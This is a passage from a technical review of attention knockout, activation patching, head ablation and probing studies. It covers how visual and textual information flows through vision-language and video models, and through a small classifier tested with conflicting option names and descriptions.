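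The measurements support this account only weakly. By the study's formula for a single target, 23 bits would require the states to predict the answer's score with an error of about one ten-millionth of its normal variation, which is implausible with some 900 examples. The study advises caution about the absolute values. It doesn't report accuracy or answer probabilities under the cut, so the size of the final drop is unknown. Those figures would also have helped confirm the direction of the cut. The printed formula may have the mask's rows and columns transposed, in which case it would cut nothing.

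Zhang provides firmer evidence that other routes can take over. Training small additions to the attention weights in every layer of Qwen3-VL-8B raised its accuracy at matching parts of similar objects by about 35 points. Copying the 32 heads' new attention patterns into the original model reproduced 35 to 51% of the gain, depending on the training run. Restoring the old patterns in the trained model removed only 13 to 17% of it. In InternVL3.5-8B, the corresponding figures were 21 to 30% and 2 to 5%. A knockout-style test alone, which measures only what the trained model loses, would have underestimated the heads' contribution.

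## What knockouts show about images, video and text

Most knockout studies of vision-language models follow the design that Zhang and colleagues published in 2024. They tested models from 2023 and 2024, which are now several generations old, so the exact layer numbers are only of historical interest. But later studies still cut the same routes, use the same nine-layer window and measure the effect the same way. The 2024 study's best-known finding, that image information enters the question in two stages, depends on details of the method that also affect the newer results.

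### The LLaVA experiment of 2024

Zhang and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 in two sizes (7 and 13 billion parameters), LLaVA-1.6 with 7 billion, and a LLaVA model built on Llama 3 with 8 billion. All four use the same image encoder. The 13-billion-parameter model has 40 layers and the others have 32. The questions came from GQA and fell into six types, with about 920 questions each on average:

| Type | Example | Answer | Questions |
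|---|---|---|---|
| Choose an attribute | "What was used to make the door, wood or metal?" | wood | 1,000 |
| Choose a category | "Which piece of furniture is striated, bed or door?" | bed | 1,000 |
| Choose a relation | which side of the bed the door is on | right | 964 |
| Compare attributes | "What is common to the bike and the dog?" | colour | 570 |
| Yes or no | "Are there either women or men that are running?" | no | 991 |
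| Give a position | "In which part of the image is the dog?" | left | 1,000 |

They kept only questions the model answered correctly, masked attention logits in windows of nine layers, and measured the relative change in the probability of the answer's first token.

In LLaVA-1.5-13b, the probability fell most when the question tokens were blocked from attending to the image. Blocking them in a window around layers 0 to 4 lowered it by about 60% on average. Blocking them around layer 10 lowered it by about 21% for four of the six question types, and by less for comparisons and yes/no questions.

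Stopping the last position from reading the question had an effect in the middle layers, where it lowered the probability by up to about 30% when the model had to choose an attribute. Stopping it from reading the image had hardly any effect, except for a slight drop on questions about where an object was.

Two further tests support this order. When Zhang and colleagues converted the last position's state into word probabilities at each layer, the answer's probability rose from near zero to between 20 and 70% in the middle layers, while the last position was still taking in information from the question. They also deleted all image tokens from the last 20 layers of LLaVA-1.6-13B, and its accuracy on six sets of questions stayed the same.

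To find out what the question tokens take from the image, Zhang and colleagues divided the image into patches that overlap an object named in the question and patches that don't. Blocking the other patches caused most of the drop near layer 0, while blocking the patches that overlap the object caused most of it near layer 10. They conclude that the question tokens first receive general information about the whole image and then details of the relevant objects.

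Zhang and colleagues also divided the question's words into groups. Around layer 10, the image information for attribute and category questions went mostly to the correct option and hardly at all to the wrong one. For questions about relations, it went mostly to words that were neither options nor object names. They point out that the options in those questions come in the middle of the sentence, where they cannot attend to the words that follow.

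### Are there really two stages?

The evidence for two separate depths is good, at least in this model. On questions about choosing an attribute, both drops appeared with every window size from one layer to 15, and they gradually merged as the window grew. This is expected if the important layers are near 0 and 10, because a 15-layer window centred on any layer from 3 to 7 covers both, while a nine-layer window is too short to do so.

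The nine-layer curve shows little about what happens within the first few layers. A window centred on layer 0 covers only layers 0 to 4, because there are no layers below 0, and a window centred on layer 4 covers layers 0 to 8. All five windows in the range of the early drop therefore block attention to the image in layers 0 to 4. The next window, centred on layer 5, leaves layer 0 open. If the drop ends there, reading the image in layer 0 alone is enough to prevent it. The drop would look the same whether the model needs layer 0 specifically or can read the image in any one of layers 0 to 4.

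The size of the early drop is also surprising. Four of the six types have two possible answers, so a model that lost the image and guessed between them would keep about half the probability. Even if the other two types lost all of theirs, the average drop would be (4 × 50 + 2 × 100)/6, or about 67%, as long as the probability stayed on the candidate answers. The drop of 60% is close to that limit, even though the question tokens could still read the image in at least 31 of the 40 layers, including those around layer 10. Either the later transfer depends on the early one, or the cut puts the question tokens into a state that later layers can't use.

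Logit masking could cause such a state. Suppose a question token in layer 0 spreads its attention evenly over LLaVA-1.5's 576 image tokens and 50 other tokens. The image receives 92% of the attention, so masking it multiplies the remaining weights by 12.5. The assumption is plausible, because *Where Does Vision Meet Language?* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows a LLaVA-1.5 example in which first-layer attention is nearly uniform across the image. If the start token already acts as a sink in layer 0, it would absorb much of the freed attention and reduce the damage.

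This doubt remains even when the patches are split into two groups, because the groups usually differ in size. If 76 patches overlap the relevant objects and 500 don't, masking the 500 multiplies the remaining weights by about 5, while masking the 76 multiplies them by only 1.14. Amplification alone would make the irrelevant patches look more important. Near layer 10, however, masking the smaller group does more damage. The evidence is therefore much stronger for the transfer of information about relevant objects than for an earlier transfer of a general impression.

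Some patches have unusually large state vectors and may hold information about the whole image rather than their own location. Zhang and colleagues tested whether these patches produced the split by leaving them, about 3 of the 576 in each image, out of both groups. The pattern stayed the same, which makes that explanation unlikely, but leaving them out hardly changes the amount of attention that each mask redistributes.

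Other results count against amplification as a full explanation. LLaVA-1.5-7b also receives 576 image tokens, but its early drop was much smaller. The Llama 3 model showed only one drop when the whole image was blocked, although the irrelevant patches still mattered in lower layers than the relevant ones did.

*Map the Flow* provides the most informative comparison. It used the same mask and window on a video model built on the same language model as LLaVA-1.5-13b. The video model receives 1,152 video tokens and, judging by the number of edges, about 115 text tokens. If attention were uniform, the video tokens would receive 91% of it, so masking them would multiply the other weights by 11. Yet the average drop in layers 1 to 5 (the same windows as Zhang's layers 0 to 4, which are numbered from 0) was 1.2%. Masking many image tokens in the first layers is therefore not always harmful, though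 it could still be in LLaVA-1.5-13b, which was trained differently and tested on different questions.

A replacement test on LLaVA-1.5-13b would show whether the drop comes from losing information specific to the image. In layers 0 to 8, the question tokens would keep their attention weights but receive the value vectors from another photograph with a different answer. All other tokens would receive the original vectors. If the probability still fell by about 60%, the question tokens would depend on information specific to the original image in those layers. If it hardly fell, the original drop would come from the mask or from the loss of a component that all images share. A second test that zeroes the attention weights would separate those two causes, because it removes the shared component without amplifying the text.

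Neither drop measures how much information normally crosses. Later layers may compensate for a blocked route, as Wu, Zhang and Zhou suggested for LLaVA-1.6-7B.

### From one image to several frames

With video, the model may also have to combine frames before it can answer. *Map the Flow* trained LLaVA-NeXT (another name for LLaVA-1.6) further on videos and compared the result with the original image model. Each video had eight frames of 144 tokens each. The questions came from five tasks in TVBench, such as deciding whether a person is putting on or taking off a jacket, or which way a cube moves. As in the LLaVA experiment, the study analysed only correct answers.

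In early to middle layers, blocking attention from each frame to earlier frames lowered the video model's answer probability. The image model did not show this pattern in most tasks. The study concludes that video training teaches the model to compare frames. That is plausible, but the image model's correct answers may include more lucky guesses, and blocking attention would not lower their probability either.

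The effect on the video model itself is clearer. Blocking attention between frames in the first 16 of its 32 layers lowered accuracy on the selected questions by 18 to 61 percentage points, while blocking it in the last 16 lowered accuracy by at most 1.7 points. For one video, the intact model answered that a purple sphere moves to the right, but with the early block it answered that the sphere moves to the left.

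The other routes also had distinct depths. These are the changes in probability for the 13-billion-parameter video model on questions about opposite actions, averaged over five neighbouring window positions:

| Cut | Layers 1–5 | 6–10 | 11–15 | 16–20 | 21–25 | 26–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question stops reading video | −1.2% | −16.7% | −29.1% | −9.2% | −0.3% | −0.2% |
| Last position stops reading question | −1.8% | −2.0% | −4.6% | −21.7% | −28.4% | −5.7% |

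Here, information moves from the video tokens to the question tokens once, most strongly around layers 11 to 15, and then from the question tokens to the last position about ten layers later.

The last position got most of the information it needed from the correct option rather than from the rest of the question. How video information reached that option depended on the task. For actions and changes of scene, it mainly came directly from the video. For the direction of a moving object or the number of moving objects, it went through other question words first. This makes sense, because those words specify which objects to follow.

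When the study removed the options and asked the model to complete a sentence such as "The gray cube moves to the", the last position also read the video directly. Cutting that direct route had made little difference in the multiple-choice version. The model was the same, so whether the last position reads the video directly depends partly on the prompt.

The study also had the model describe a video and measured the probability of each new verb. As the answer included more verbs, the last position depended less on the video and the question and more on the words already generated. When Kaduri and colleagues had a model describe images, it also combined information read directly from the image with information stored in the prompt. A result for a one-word answer may therefore not apply to a paragraph.

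*Map the Flow* then tested whether the routes it had identified were sufficient. It allowed three kinds of attention only in the layers where they had mattered: between frames, from the question to the video, and from the last position to the question. It blocked the last position's direct access to the video in every layer. In the 7-billion-parameter model, this kept 42% of the edges. Accuracy on TVBench was 51.2%, compared with 51.5% for the intact model. On TOMATO, a benchmark the study had not used to choose the layers, accuracy was 29.2%, compared with 30.2%. Keeping a random 42% of the edges gave 40.1% on TVBench and 23.1% on TOMATO.

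The small losses are good evidence that the blocked edges are collectively dispensable. The comparison with random blocking is weaker evidence. Over 80% of this model's edges connect one video token to another, so most of the savings come from a large and probably redundant group. Random blocking also removes more than half of the much scarcer edges through which the last position attends to the question. A fairer control would remove the same number of edges from each group.

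### Comparing two descriptions of a video

Testa and colleagues (September 2026) looked more closely at which words receive information from the video. They gave Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision, each with 7 billion parameters, 16 frames from a video and two Italian sentences. One sentence described the video correctly and the other differed in a single detail, such as whether a girl is upset because of a cockroach or a loud noise. The 4,800 pairs covered 100 videos and were divided equally among spatial, temporal and causal details.

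The instruction was always to choose the correct description. To score a sentence, Testa and colleagues inserted it as the model's answer and added up the log-probabilities of its tokens. The model counted as correct if the true sentence scored higher. They masked the video from one part of the text at a time, in all layers. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the loss from removing the video altogether in the last row:

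| Text that stops reading the video | Qwen spatial | Qwen temporal | Qwen causal | LLaVA spatial | LLaVA temporal | LLaVA causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | +0.1 | −1.5 | −0.8 | −0.6 | −4.9 | −0.3 |
| Option A | −5.0 | −6.5 | −7.9 | −7.9 | −0.9 | −8.8 |
| Option B | −2.6 | −4.5 | −4.9 | −6.5 | −0.4 | −8.5 |
| Instruction and both options | −11.8 | −5.1 | −15.5 | −10.6 | −10.6 | −12.6 |
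| Answer | −0.4 | −0.7 | +0.3 | −1.4 | −1.0 | +0.2 |
| No video | −13 | −4 | −19 | −13 | −6 | −15 |

For spatial and causal details, blocking the instruction and both options from attending to the video removed roughly 80 to 90% of the accuracy gain from the video. Blocking the instruction alone or the answer alone removed almost none of it, so the video affects the choice mainly through the options. Blocking the instruction alone also serves as a control. It masks the same video tokens in the same layers, so the loss of accuracy evidently depends on which positions can no longer attend to them.

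This result is compatible with the LLaVA experiment, where the question was important. A GQA question names the objects to look for, but the instruction here is the same for every video and doesn't name anything in the video. The options contain all the words the model has to check against the video.

A knockout can change many more answers than the drop in accuracy suggests. With the instruction and both options blocked from attending to the video, Qwen2.5-VL changed its choice on 26.4% of the spatial pairs, but accuracy fell by only 11.8 points because about 19% of the choices went from right to wrong and 7% from wrong to right. Blocking one option also makes the comparison uneven, because only the other option can still take in visual information. In Qwen2.5-VL, the separate losses for A and B add up to less than the loss from the combined cut on spatial and causal pairs, but in LLaVA-OneVision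 they add up to more, so the separate losses can't be treated as shares of the combined loss.

The temporal results are hard to use. Even with the video, the two models chose the true sentence only 43% and 44% of the time, but they were right 77% and 73% of the time when they had to answer with the letter A or B. Much of the problem comes from scoring whole sentences. In the largest group, 523 pairs whose true sentence contained "while", Qwen2.5-VL scored 13% with the video and 12% without it, so the wording seems to outweigh the video. In LLaVA-OneVision, blocking the instruction and options lowered the score by 10.6 points, more than removing the video entirely, and the extra loss can't come from missing video information.

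Testa and colleagues also blocked visual information from reaching only certain words in the options. Blocking it from nouns had some of the largest effects, and blocking it from verbs mattered more in temporal pairs than elsewhere. In LLaVA-OneVision, the most affected words were often those that distinguished the two sentences. An English version with 200 pairs of each kind gave broadly the same results, though the temporal pairs behaved somewhat differently.

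The study computed scores at every layer by applying the model's output head to the intermediate states. The effect of blocking the options became strongest in middle to late layers, and a clear preference for the true sentence appeared from about layer 22. Because the study blocked attention in every layer, the curves show where the missing information starts to affect the answer's score. Without the block, the options may receive that information from the video many layers earlier. Finding the layers where this transfer happens would require blocking only a window of layers, as in *Map the Flow*.

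### When the image and the text disagree

The studies so far in this section use text that specifies what to look for but does not supply a competing answer. *Instruction Anchor* (February 2026), described earlier, gave models an image and a text that disagreed. It found that the words naming the source to follow collect information from both. Zhang, Xu and colleagues used 2,000 such cases and observed the same pattern in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, two sizes of InternVL3, and a small DeepSeek model that uses only part of its network for each token.

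Their measure suits a conflict between two answers better than the probability of a single answer does. They took the probabilities of the two competing answers, including synonyms, and rescaled them to sum to one. They then used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much the cut changed this distribution, with a minus sign if the instructed answer lost probability. Like a margin, this score is unaffected when a cut lowers both probabilities in the same proportion. This makes general disturbance a less likely explanation, although a disturbance could still favour one answer.

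They also asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B to describe images accompanied by misleading text, and blocked attention in layers 14 to 16. The scores measure how closely the description matches reference captions:

| Cut in layers 14 to 16 | METEOR | CIDEr | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0 | 18.6 | 13.5 |
| Misleading text stops reading the image | 19.6 | 18.5 | 13.3 |
| Generated tokens stop reading the image | 20.0 | 18.4 | 13.6 |
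| Instruction stops reading the image | 2.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The contrast between the last two rows strongly suggests that the instruction matters more than direct reading in these layers. But the scores fall further than a loss of detail would explain, because the instruction could still read the image in the other 25 layers, and a fluent description based on the misleading text would probably share some words with the references. As with the apologies that Kaduri and colleagues observed, the scores may be low because the model failed to start the description, and so may not show how much image information the instruction carries. Supplying fixed opening words would test this here too.

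To find out which attention heads settle the conflict, Zhang, Xu and colleagues ranked the heads by how much they favoured the instructed answer at the instruction tokens. They then set the outputs of the top 40 heads, about 5% of the total, to zero at those tokens. The model followed instructions to use the text about 60 percentage points less often, while removing random heads had little effect. Removing the top 30 barely changed accuracy on a test of reading text in images (from 63.1% to 63.3%) and lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 68.3% to 66.9%. Amplifying the outputs of 30 top heads corrected up to about 60% of the cases the model had got wrong.

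This intervention removes everything a head writes to the instruction tokens, including information from other parts of the text, so it is not an attention knockout between two streams. It does show that the heads affect the choice between the sources. Together with the knockout, it supports the view that the instruction tokens help determine that choice rather than only passing on both inputs.

### Zeroing the image instead of cutting edges

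Song and colleagues (January 2026) tested at which layers the image matters, using seven models and six sets of questions. They set the states of all image tokens to zero at one layer at a time. They call this masking, although it does not change the attention mask. Accuracy fell sharply when they did this at a few layers in the first half of the network, but beyond layers 18 to 20 it usually made little difference. In LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT, InstructBLIP and ViP-LLaVA, accuracy fell again at one late layer, such as layer 29. They interpret this as a "review", in which the model uses the image again before answering.

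The general decline in dependence agrees with the knockout studies, but the late review is much less certain. Each layer passes its states to the next, so overwriting the image at layer 25 also removes it from layer 29. If the model needed the image at layer 29, zeroing it at layer 25 should do at least as much harm. The reported harm is specific to layer 29, so it is probably not caused by missing image information. The same objection applies to sharp drops at single early layers if the intervention did less harm in the layers just before them. The objection would fail only if the code restored the original states after each layer, which the description of the method doesn't suggest.

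The zeros themselves could cause the drop. LLaVA-1.5's attention has no bias terms, so a state of zeros produces a key of zeros and therefore a logit of zero. Other tokens can still attend to that position. Hundreds of image tokens can then take attention away from the text and return values of zero. The damage would depend on the other logits in each layer, so it could be large in one layer and small in the next.

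Song and colleagues also found that in LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT, attention at layer 29 differs more from the final layer's attention than attention in the layers just before 29 does. This change in attention doesn't show that the answer depends on it. Blocking attention from all text tokens to the image from layer 25 upward would test this directly. Zhang and colleagues did something similar when they deleted the image from the last 20 layers of LLaVA-1.6-13B without losing accuracy, but that model is larger and may behave differently.

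### Do the differences come from the models or the methods?

| Study | Main models | Task | Layers changed | Scheme | Where text takes in the image or video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (2024) | four LLaVA models | short answers about images | windows of 9 | logit masking | question, including the correct option |
| *Map the Flow* | four video models | multiple choice, some open answers | windows of 9 | logit masking | options, or the last position without options |
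| Testa and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-OneVision | choice between two descriptions | all | logit masking | options |
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 | conflict between image and text | windows of 3 | logit masking | words naming the source to follow |
| Song and colleagues | seven models | short answers about images | one at a time | image states set to zero | not tested |

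The four studies that mask logits all put the image or video before the text that attends to it. All four found that visual information usually moves into the text first, and then from the text to the answer position. The audio-visual study described earlier found the same order. The finding holds across several model families and a range of tasks, so it is unlikely to depend on a quirk of LLaVA. But logit masking could distort the results of all four studies in the same way, and none of them independently checks that method.

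The studies disagree about which text tokens matter mainly because their prompts differ. A question about a door requires the model to find an object, a choice between descriptions requires it to check the options, and a conflict requires it to follow one source. In each case, the information gathers at words that help determine the answer. The position of these words also matters, because a token can receive information only from what comes before it.

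Differences in task also explain much of the disagreement about whether the last position reads directly from the image. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, note that an earlier knockout study found a direct route from the image to the last position for recognising objects, whereas Zhang and colleagues found a route through the question. They compared tasks within Qwen3-VL-4B by replacing the text tokens' states with those from a run on a different image. On photographs, the model's answer followed the replacement states in 91% of questions about spatial relations but only 3% of questions about which object was shown. Listing the possible answers in the prompt made the model rely more on the text tokens for recognition too. These results fit the change that *Map the Flow* reports after removing the options.

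Differences in depth are more likely to come from the models. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the clearest comparison. It stopped all tokens after the image from reading the relevant object, in groups of four layers. The same method did the most harm in the early to middle layers of LLaVA models but in the middle to later layers of InternVL. However, a model's family does not reliably predict the depth. In *Map the Flow*, a small InternVL model took in the video at about the same depth as the LLaVA models, with the largest drop in layers 11 to 15 of 32.

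The early drop in LLaVA-1.5-13b can't come from the size of its language model alone, because the video model with the same language model lacks it. It can't come from the window or the masking scheme alone either, because both studies used the same ones. The remaining explanations are the further training, the questions, or an interaction between the mask and one model. Running both models on the same GQA questions, with each still image repeated as frames for the video model, would separate the first two.

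Token order can change the route information takes, even in the same model on the same task. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) stopped the answer position from reading the question when it came after the image, and accuracy fell from 58.8% to 53.2%. When the question came before the image, the same knockout had no effect, and the answer position read the image instead. Testa and colleagues also put the text before the video in Qwen2.5-VL, then stopped the video tokens from reading the text. The effects were weaker and less concentrated in the options than with the usual order. The team could not repeat the test in LLaVA-OneVision because its template always moves the video to the front.

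*Read Together, Answer Apart* (2026) found that in longer conversations, the tokens of earlier questions about an image pass visual context to later questions, so blocking only the final question from reading the image would leave that route open. The studies also group the parts of the reply differently. Zhang and colleagues cut only the last position of the prompt, while Testa and colleagues cut the whole answer. Osaka and colleagues cut the question, the header that opens the reply and the generated tokens separately, from a chosen layer upward. Applying Osaka and colleagues' division to the same questions in several models would show whether "the answer reads the text" means the same thing in each.

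## Checking a knockout against other methods

If cutting a route changes the answer, the model needed that route under the conditions of the experiment. The change doesn't show what information the route carries, or whether that information would be enough to produce the answer. Salazar and colleagues add that a knockout measures how much a model loses without a route, not whether it uses the route in a normal run. Other methods can test what the knockout doesn't, though their results sometimes conflict with the knockout's.

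### Finding out what a route carries

Activation patching copies internal states from one run of a model into another and records how the output changes. Causal tracing is an early form of it. Patching only the edges that a knockout has identified shows what those edges transmit.

In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) did this with three small transformers they had trained to convert numbers. Each prompt gives a number N, a base B and a digit position D, and the model must return that digit of N in base B. For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, the answer is 15. The models answered 99.83% of new combinations correctly.

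When Darade and Thorat stopped the output positions from attending to the token for D in all ten layers, accuracy fell to 32%. Blocking this attention in only the last six layers barely reduced accuracy, but blocking it in every layer except the lowest reduced accuracy to 35%. The output positions therefore needed to attend to this token in the early layers.

The token for D comes after N and B, so it could have passed on information about all three. Linear probes seemed to support this, since they recovered the quotient $N/B^D$, a step in the obvious formula for the answer, from the token's state with $R^2$ = 0.96. Darade and Thorat then replaced the keys and values that the output positions read from this token with those from another prompt, the donor. When the donor differed only in N or only in B, the models always kept their original answer. When it differed only in D, they gave the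 donor's answer 99.84% of the time.

The route therefore carries D, and the output positions do not take the quotient from it. Knockout correctly identified the route, but the probe results were misleading about what it carried. Probes could recover much of the quotient even from untrained networks, so its presence was partly a by-product of the architecture and the input format.

### Breaking an answer and restoring it

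*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes two directions of patching. Denoising copies states from an intact run into a run on an altered prompt, and tests whether those states are enough to restore the answer. Noising copies states from the altered run into the intact one, and tests whether the original states are needed to keep the answer. A knockout resembles noising because it also starts from an intact run and tests whether an intervention breaks the answer.

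Noising and denoising can give different results when routes interact. Suppose two routes, A and B, lead to an answer. If the model needs both routes, noising A makes the answer wrong, but denoising A can't restore the right answer while B is still corrupted. If either route is enough, denoising A restores the right answer, but noising A alone doesn't change it.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the effect of noising equals the effect of denoising plus an interaction term. Let $Y_{11}$ be the score with both routes intact, $Y_{10}$ the score with only A intact, $Y_{01}$ with only B intact and $Y_{00}$ with neither:

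$$\text{interaction} = Y_{11} - Y_{10} - Y_{01} + Y_{00}$$

This is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 if the model needs both routes, and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 if either route alone is enough. The term can be large in real models. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the attention heads of GPT-2 medium by each direction. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.15 on a task about names in a sentence and 0.996 on a task where the prompts differed in a single word.

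*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) proves, for a simple additive model, that removal and patching can disagree even when components don't interact. Removing a component takes away its contribution to the current input, whereas patching replaces that contribution with the one it makes on another input. Suppose the sign of a score determines the answer, and two components each contribute −0.5, totaling −1. On another input, each would contribute 1. Removing one component leaves −0.5, so the answer stays the same. Patching one gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the answer flips. Each component therefore looks unnecessary when removed, even though patching it changes the answer. If a component instead contributes the same amount on both inputs, patching it changes nothing, even if removing it does a lot of harm.

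Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, found a disagreement of this kind in trained networks. Their two-layer transformers had to copy either the first or the last symbol of a string, depending on the examples in the prompt. In models that had seen mostly copy-last examples early in training, replacing the second attention layer's output with its average left copy-last accuracy at 99.1%. But when the examples in the prompt pointed to the wrong task, restoring the input to that layer's keys brought back part of the copy-last behaviour, and restoring the input to the MLP brought back more. The attention layer could therefore carry information about the task, although the models didn't depend on it.

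### Heads, probes and attention maps

Head ablation replaces the whole output of an attention head with zero or an average. It can identify which component moves the information, but it can miss a route that many heads share. *Conditional Co-Ablation* found that backup heads in GPT-2 small contributed more as the researchers removed more of the heads that normally perform the task. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), patching showed that information about a word and a letter moved to later tokens, but found no single head that consistently restored it.

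Neither a probe nor an attention map shows what the model's answer depends on. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews studies in which removing strongly attended tokens had little effect, while removing weakly attended ones sometimes did serious damage.

Attention maps take little compute, so they are still useful for finding routes to test. In *Back to the Question*, the relevant image received 57–66% of the question tokens' attention to images when there was one distractor, but far less when there were five. This suggested that the distractors act through the question tokens, and the knockout confirmed it. The last position's attention to images hardly rose with more distractors, which fits the small effect of blocking that position.

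Even several methods together can leave it unclear what information a route carries. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, studied heads in Qwen2.5-7B that the model needed to add and subtract clock times. Probes could decode information about the task from these heads, and restoring the leading head's states at the prompt positions repaired 82% of the damage from ablation. But moving the states from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt did not specifically transfer "add". It raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, while states from a control prompt that also required subtraction raised it by 1.338.

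### When an option's name contradicts its description

*Deneb-Vritra* applied knockout, patching, head ablation, probes and attention maps to the same model, Laya, which has 421 million parameters. Laya takes a question, a text and a set of options as input. Each option has a marker token, a short name and a one-sentence description. The encoder has 28 layers with 16 heads each, and its tokens can attend to tokens both before and after them. After two more attention layers, the model scores each option at its marker.

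The study moved each option's name onto the next option's description, so that names and descriptions conflicted. Suppose a customer complains about an invoice, and the options are "billing", "technical" and "other". "Billing" is now paired with the description of technical problems, and "other" with the description of billing problems. A model chooses "other" if it follows the descriptions and "billing" if it follows the names.

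The study's 951 synthetic questions used four sets of options: departments, topics, hardware failures and sentiments. The interventions used 80 questions from each set. The study used departments and topics to select layers and heads, and kept hardware failures and sentiments for testing.

To make the interventions, the study replaced the encoder's attention function with its own version and ran it in 32-bit precision. On 48 questions, the modified model's logits differed from the original's by at most 0.00006, and it chose the same options. Patching a layer with its own states changed nothing, as expected.

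The table shows results for a version of Laya fine-tuned for the study on these four kinds of question. The first two columns of figures give the share of swapped questions on which the model followed the name.

| Attention blocked | All 320 questions | 160 test questions | Accuracy with original names |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 75.0% | 90.3% |
| Marker to its option's name, layers 14–17 | 16.2% | 19.4% | 90.0% |
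| Marker to its option's name, all layers | 3.8% | 1.9% | 90.6% |
| Marker to its option's description, layers 14–17 | 86.2% | 90.6% | 88.4% |
| Marker to its option's description, all layers | 88.1% | 90.6% | 88.4% |

Blocking the names in layers 14 to 17 raised the share of test answers that matched the right description from 23.1% to 77.5%. Blocking the descriptions had the opposite effect, so a general disturbance is unlikely to explain the result.

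The study also tested six control routes, such as marker to question and name to description. Blocking any one of them in four-layer windows changed the rate of name-following by no more than 5.9 percentage points. But stopping each option's words from reading the other options in all encoder layers raised the rate by about nine points.

In another control, blocking the markers from attending to the text in all 28 layers left accuracy with the original names at 90.3%, although the text determines which option is right. The name and description tokens probably attend to the text themselves, so they can pass information to the marker about how well its option fits. The layers after the encoder could also supply this information. Skipping them lowered accuracy only to 89.4%, but a better test would skip them and block the markers from the text at the same time.

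### Where patching agrees

The study then copied states from the run with the original names into the run with swapped names. It measured restoration as the share of the lost margin that returned, where the margin is the correct option's lead over its strongest competitor.

| States restored | Questions | Layer 12 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 20 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markers | selection | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
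| Markers | test | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Names | selection | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Names | test | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.00 |

Restoring the markers before layer 13 had almost no effect, because information from the swapped names still reached them in the next few layers. Restoring the names at that depth worked well, because the markers then received information from the correct names. From layer 16 on, the markers held most of the information used for the decision, and restoring the names helped less and less. Restoring the description, text or question tokens had no effect at any depth.

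The sharp rise at layer 16 also matches the single-layer knockouts. Blocking the names at that layer reduced name-following by 41.2 points, more than at any other layer. The near-perfect restoration in the last layers is weaker evidence, because a late state already contains the result of everything the intact run computed before it.

### Where attention, heads and probes differ

Attention to the names was a reasonable guide to the layers where blocking it had the most effect. Across the 13 four-layer windows, the amount of attention and the effect of blocking it had a rank correlation of 0.73. The windows overlap, so they provide fewer than 13 independent comparisons.

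Across heads, the correlation between attention to the names and the effect of ablation was 0.01. Head 1 in layer 16 gave 74.8% of its attention to the names, more than any other head, but was not among the 20 heads with the largest effects. Head 4 in layer 15 had the second-largest effect, though it gave almost no attention to the names. Such a head may prepare information that other heads read later, or it may change the tokens they read.

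Ablating any single head changed the rate of name-following by at most 8.8 points. On the test questions, ablating the top ten heads lowered the rate only from 75.0% to 66.9%. Ablating the top 80 lowered it to 29.4%, but accuracy with the original names fell to 41.9%. The knockout was more effective and did less damage because it blocked one kind of attention in all 64 heads in four layers and left their other functions intact.

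Probes could identify an option's name from its marker with at least 90% accuracy already at layer 0. But blocking the markers from reading the names in windows within layers 0 to 7 changed name-following by at most 0.6 points. The marker therefore held the name long before the decision depended on reading it again. A more specific probe for the option with the *right* name agreed better with the knockout results. From layer 16, it clearly outperformed a probe for the right description.

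To test whether the model used the information that this second kind of probe had found, the study removed the probe's direction from the marker states. The model's choices didn't change, but the edit moved the difference between the two competing scores by only 0.11 logits on average, less than removing a random direction did. The edit was therefore too weak to show whether the model used that information.

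### Why conflicting inputs make a sharper test

With the original names, both the name and the description identify the right option, so blocking either one has little effect on accuracy. Accuracy was 90.3% in the intact model, 90.6% when the markers couldn't attend to the names in any layer, and 88.4% when they couldn't attend to the descriptions. A researcher who had tested only these inputs might have concluded that neither route mattered.

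Removing both streams shows that the model needs at least one. On the full set of 951 questions, accuracy was 83.8% without descriptions and 86.3% with the names blocked in all layers. With both changes, it fell to 12.7%, below the roughly 25% expected from random guessing.

Swapping the names makes the two streams support different answers, so a researcher can see which one the model follows without removing both. The option with the right name led the option with the right description by a median of 12.2 logits. Blocking the names in layers 14 to 17 lowered this lead to −22.4, and blocking the descriptions raised it to 23.0.

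The design also revealed a route that didn't show in the model's behaviour. The study trained another version of Laya on questions with changed names, including names moved onto other descriptions. This version followed a swapped name only 11.2% of the time, as if it had stopped reading names. Blocking the descriptions in layers 14 to 17 raised this to 55.9%. The training had apparently strengthened the influence of the descriptions and left the name route in place.

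Other studies create conflicts between images and text. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, paired a picture of a dog with the caption "A photo of a cat" and asked models to report what either the image or the caption showed. The models often favoured one source regardless of which they were asked about, and the favoured source varied between models.

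A conflict can also change which heads a model uses. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) tested a model on images that contradicted its stored knowledge and identified heads that it used specifically under conflict. A route that determines the output when inputs conflict may therefore matter less when they agree. Testing both kinds of input, as *Deneb-Vritra* did, can show whether it does.

### How far the Laya result extends

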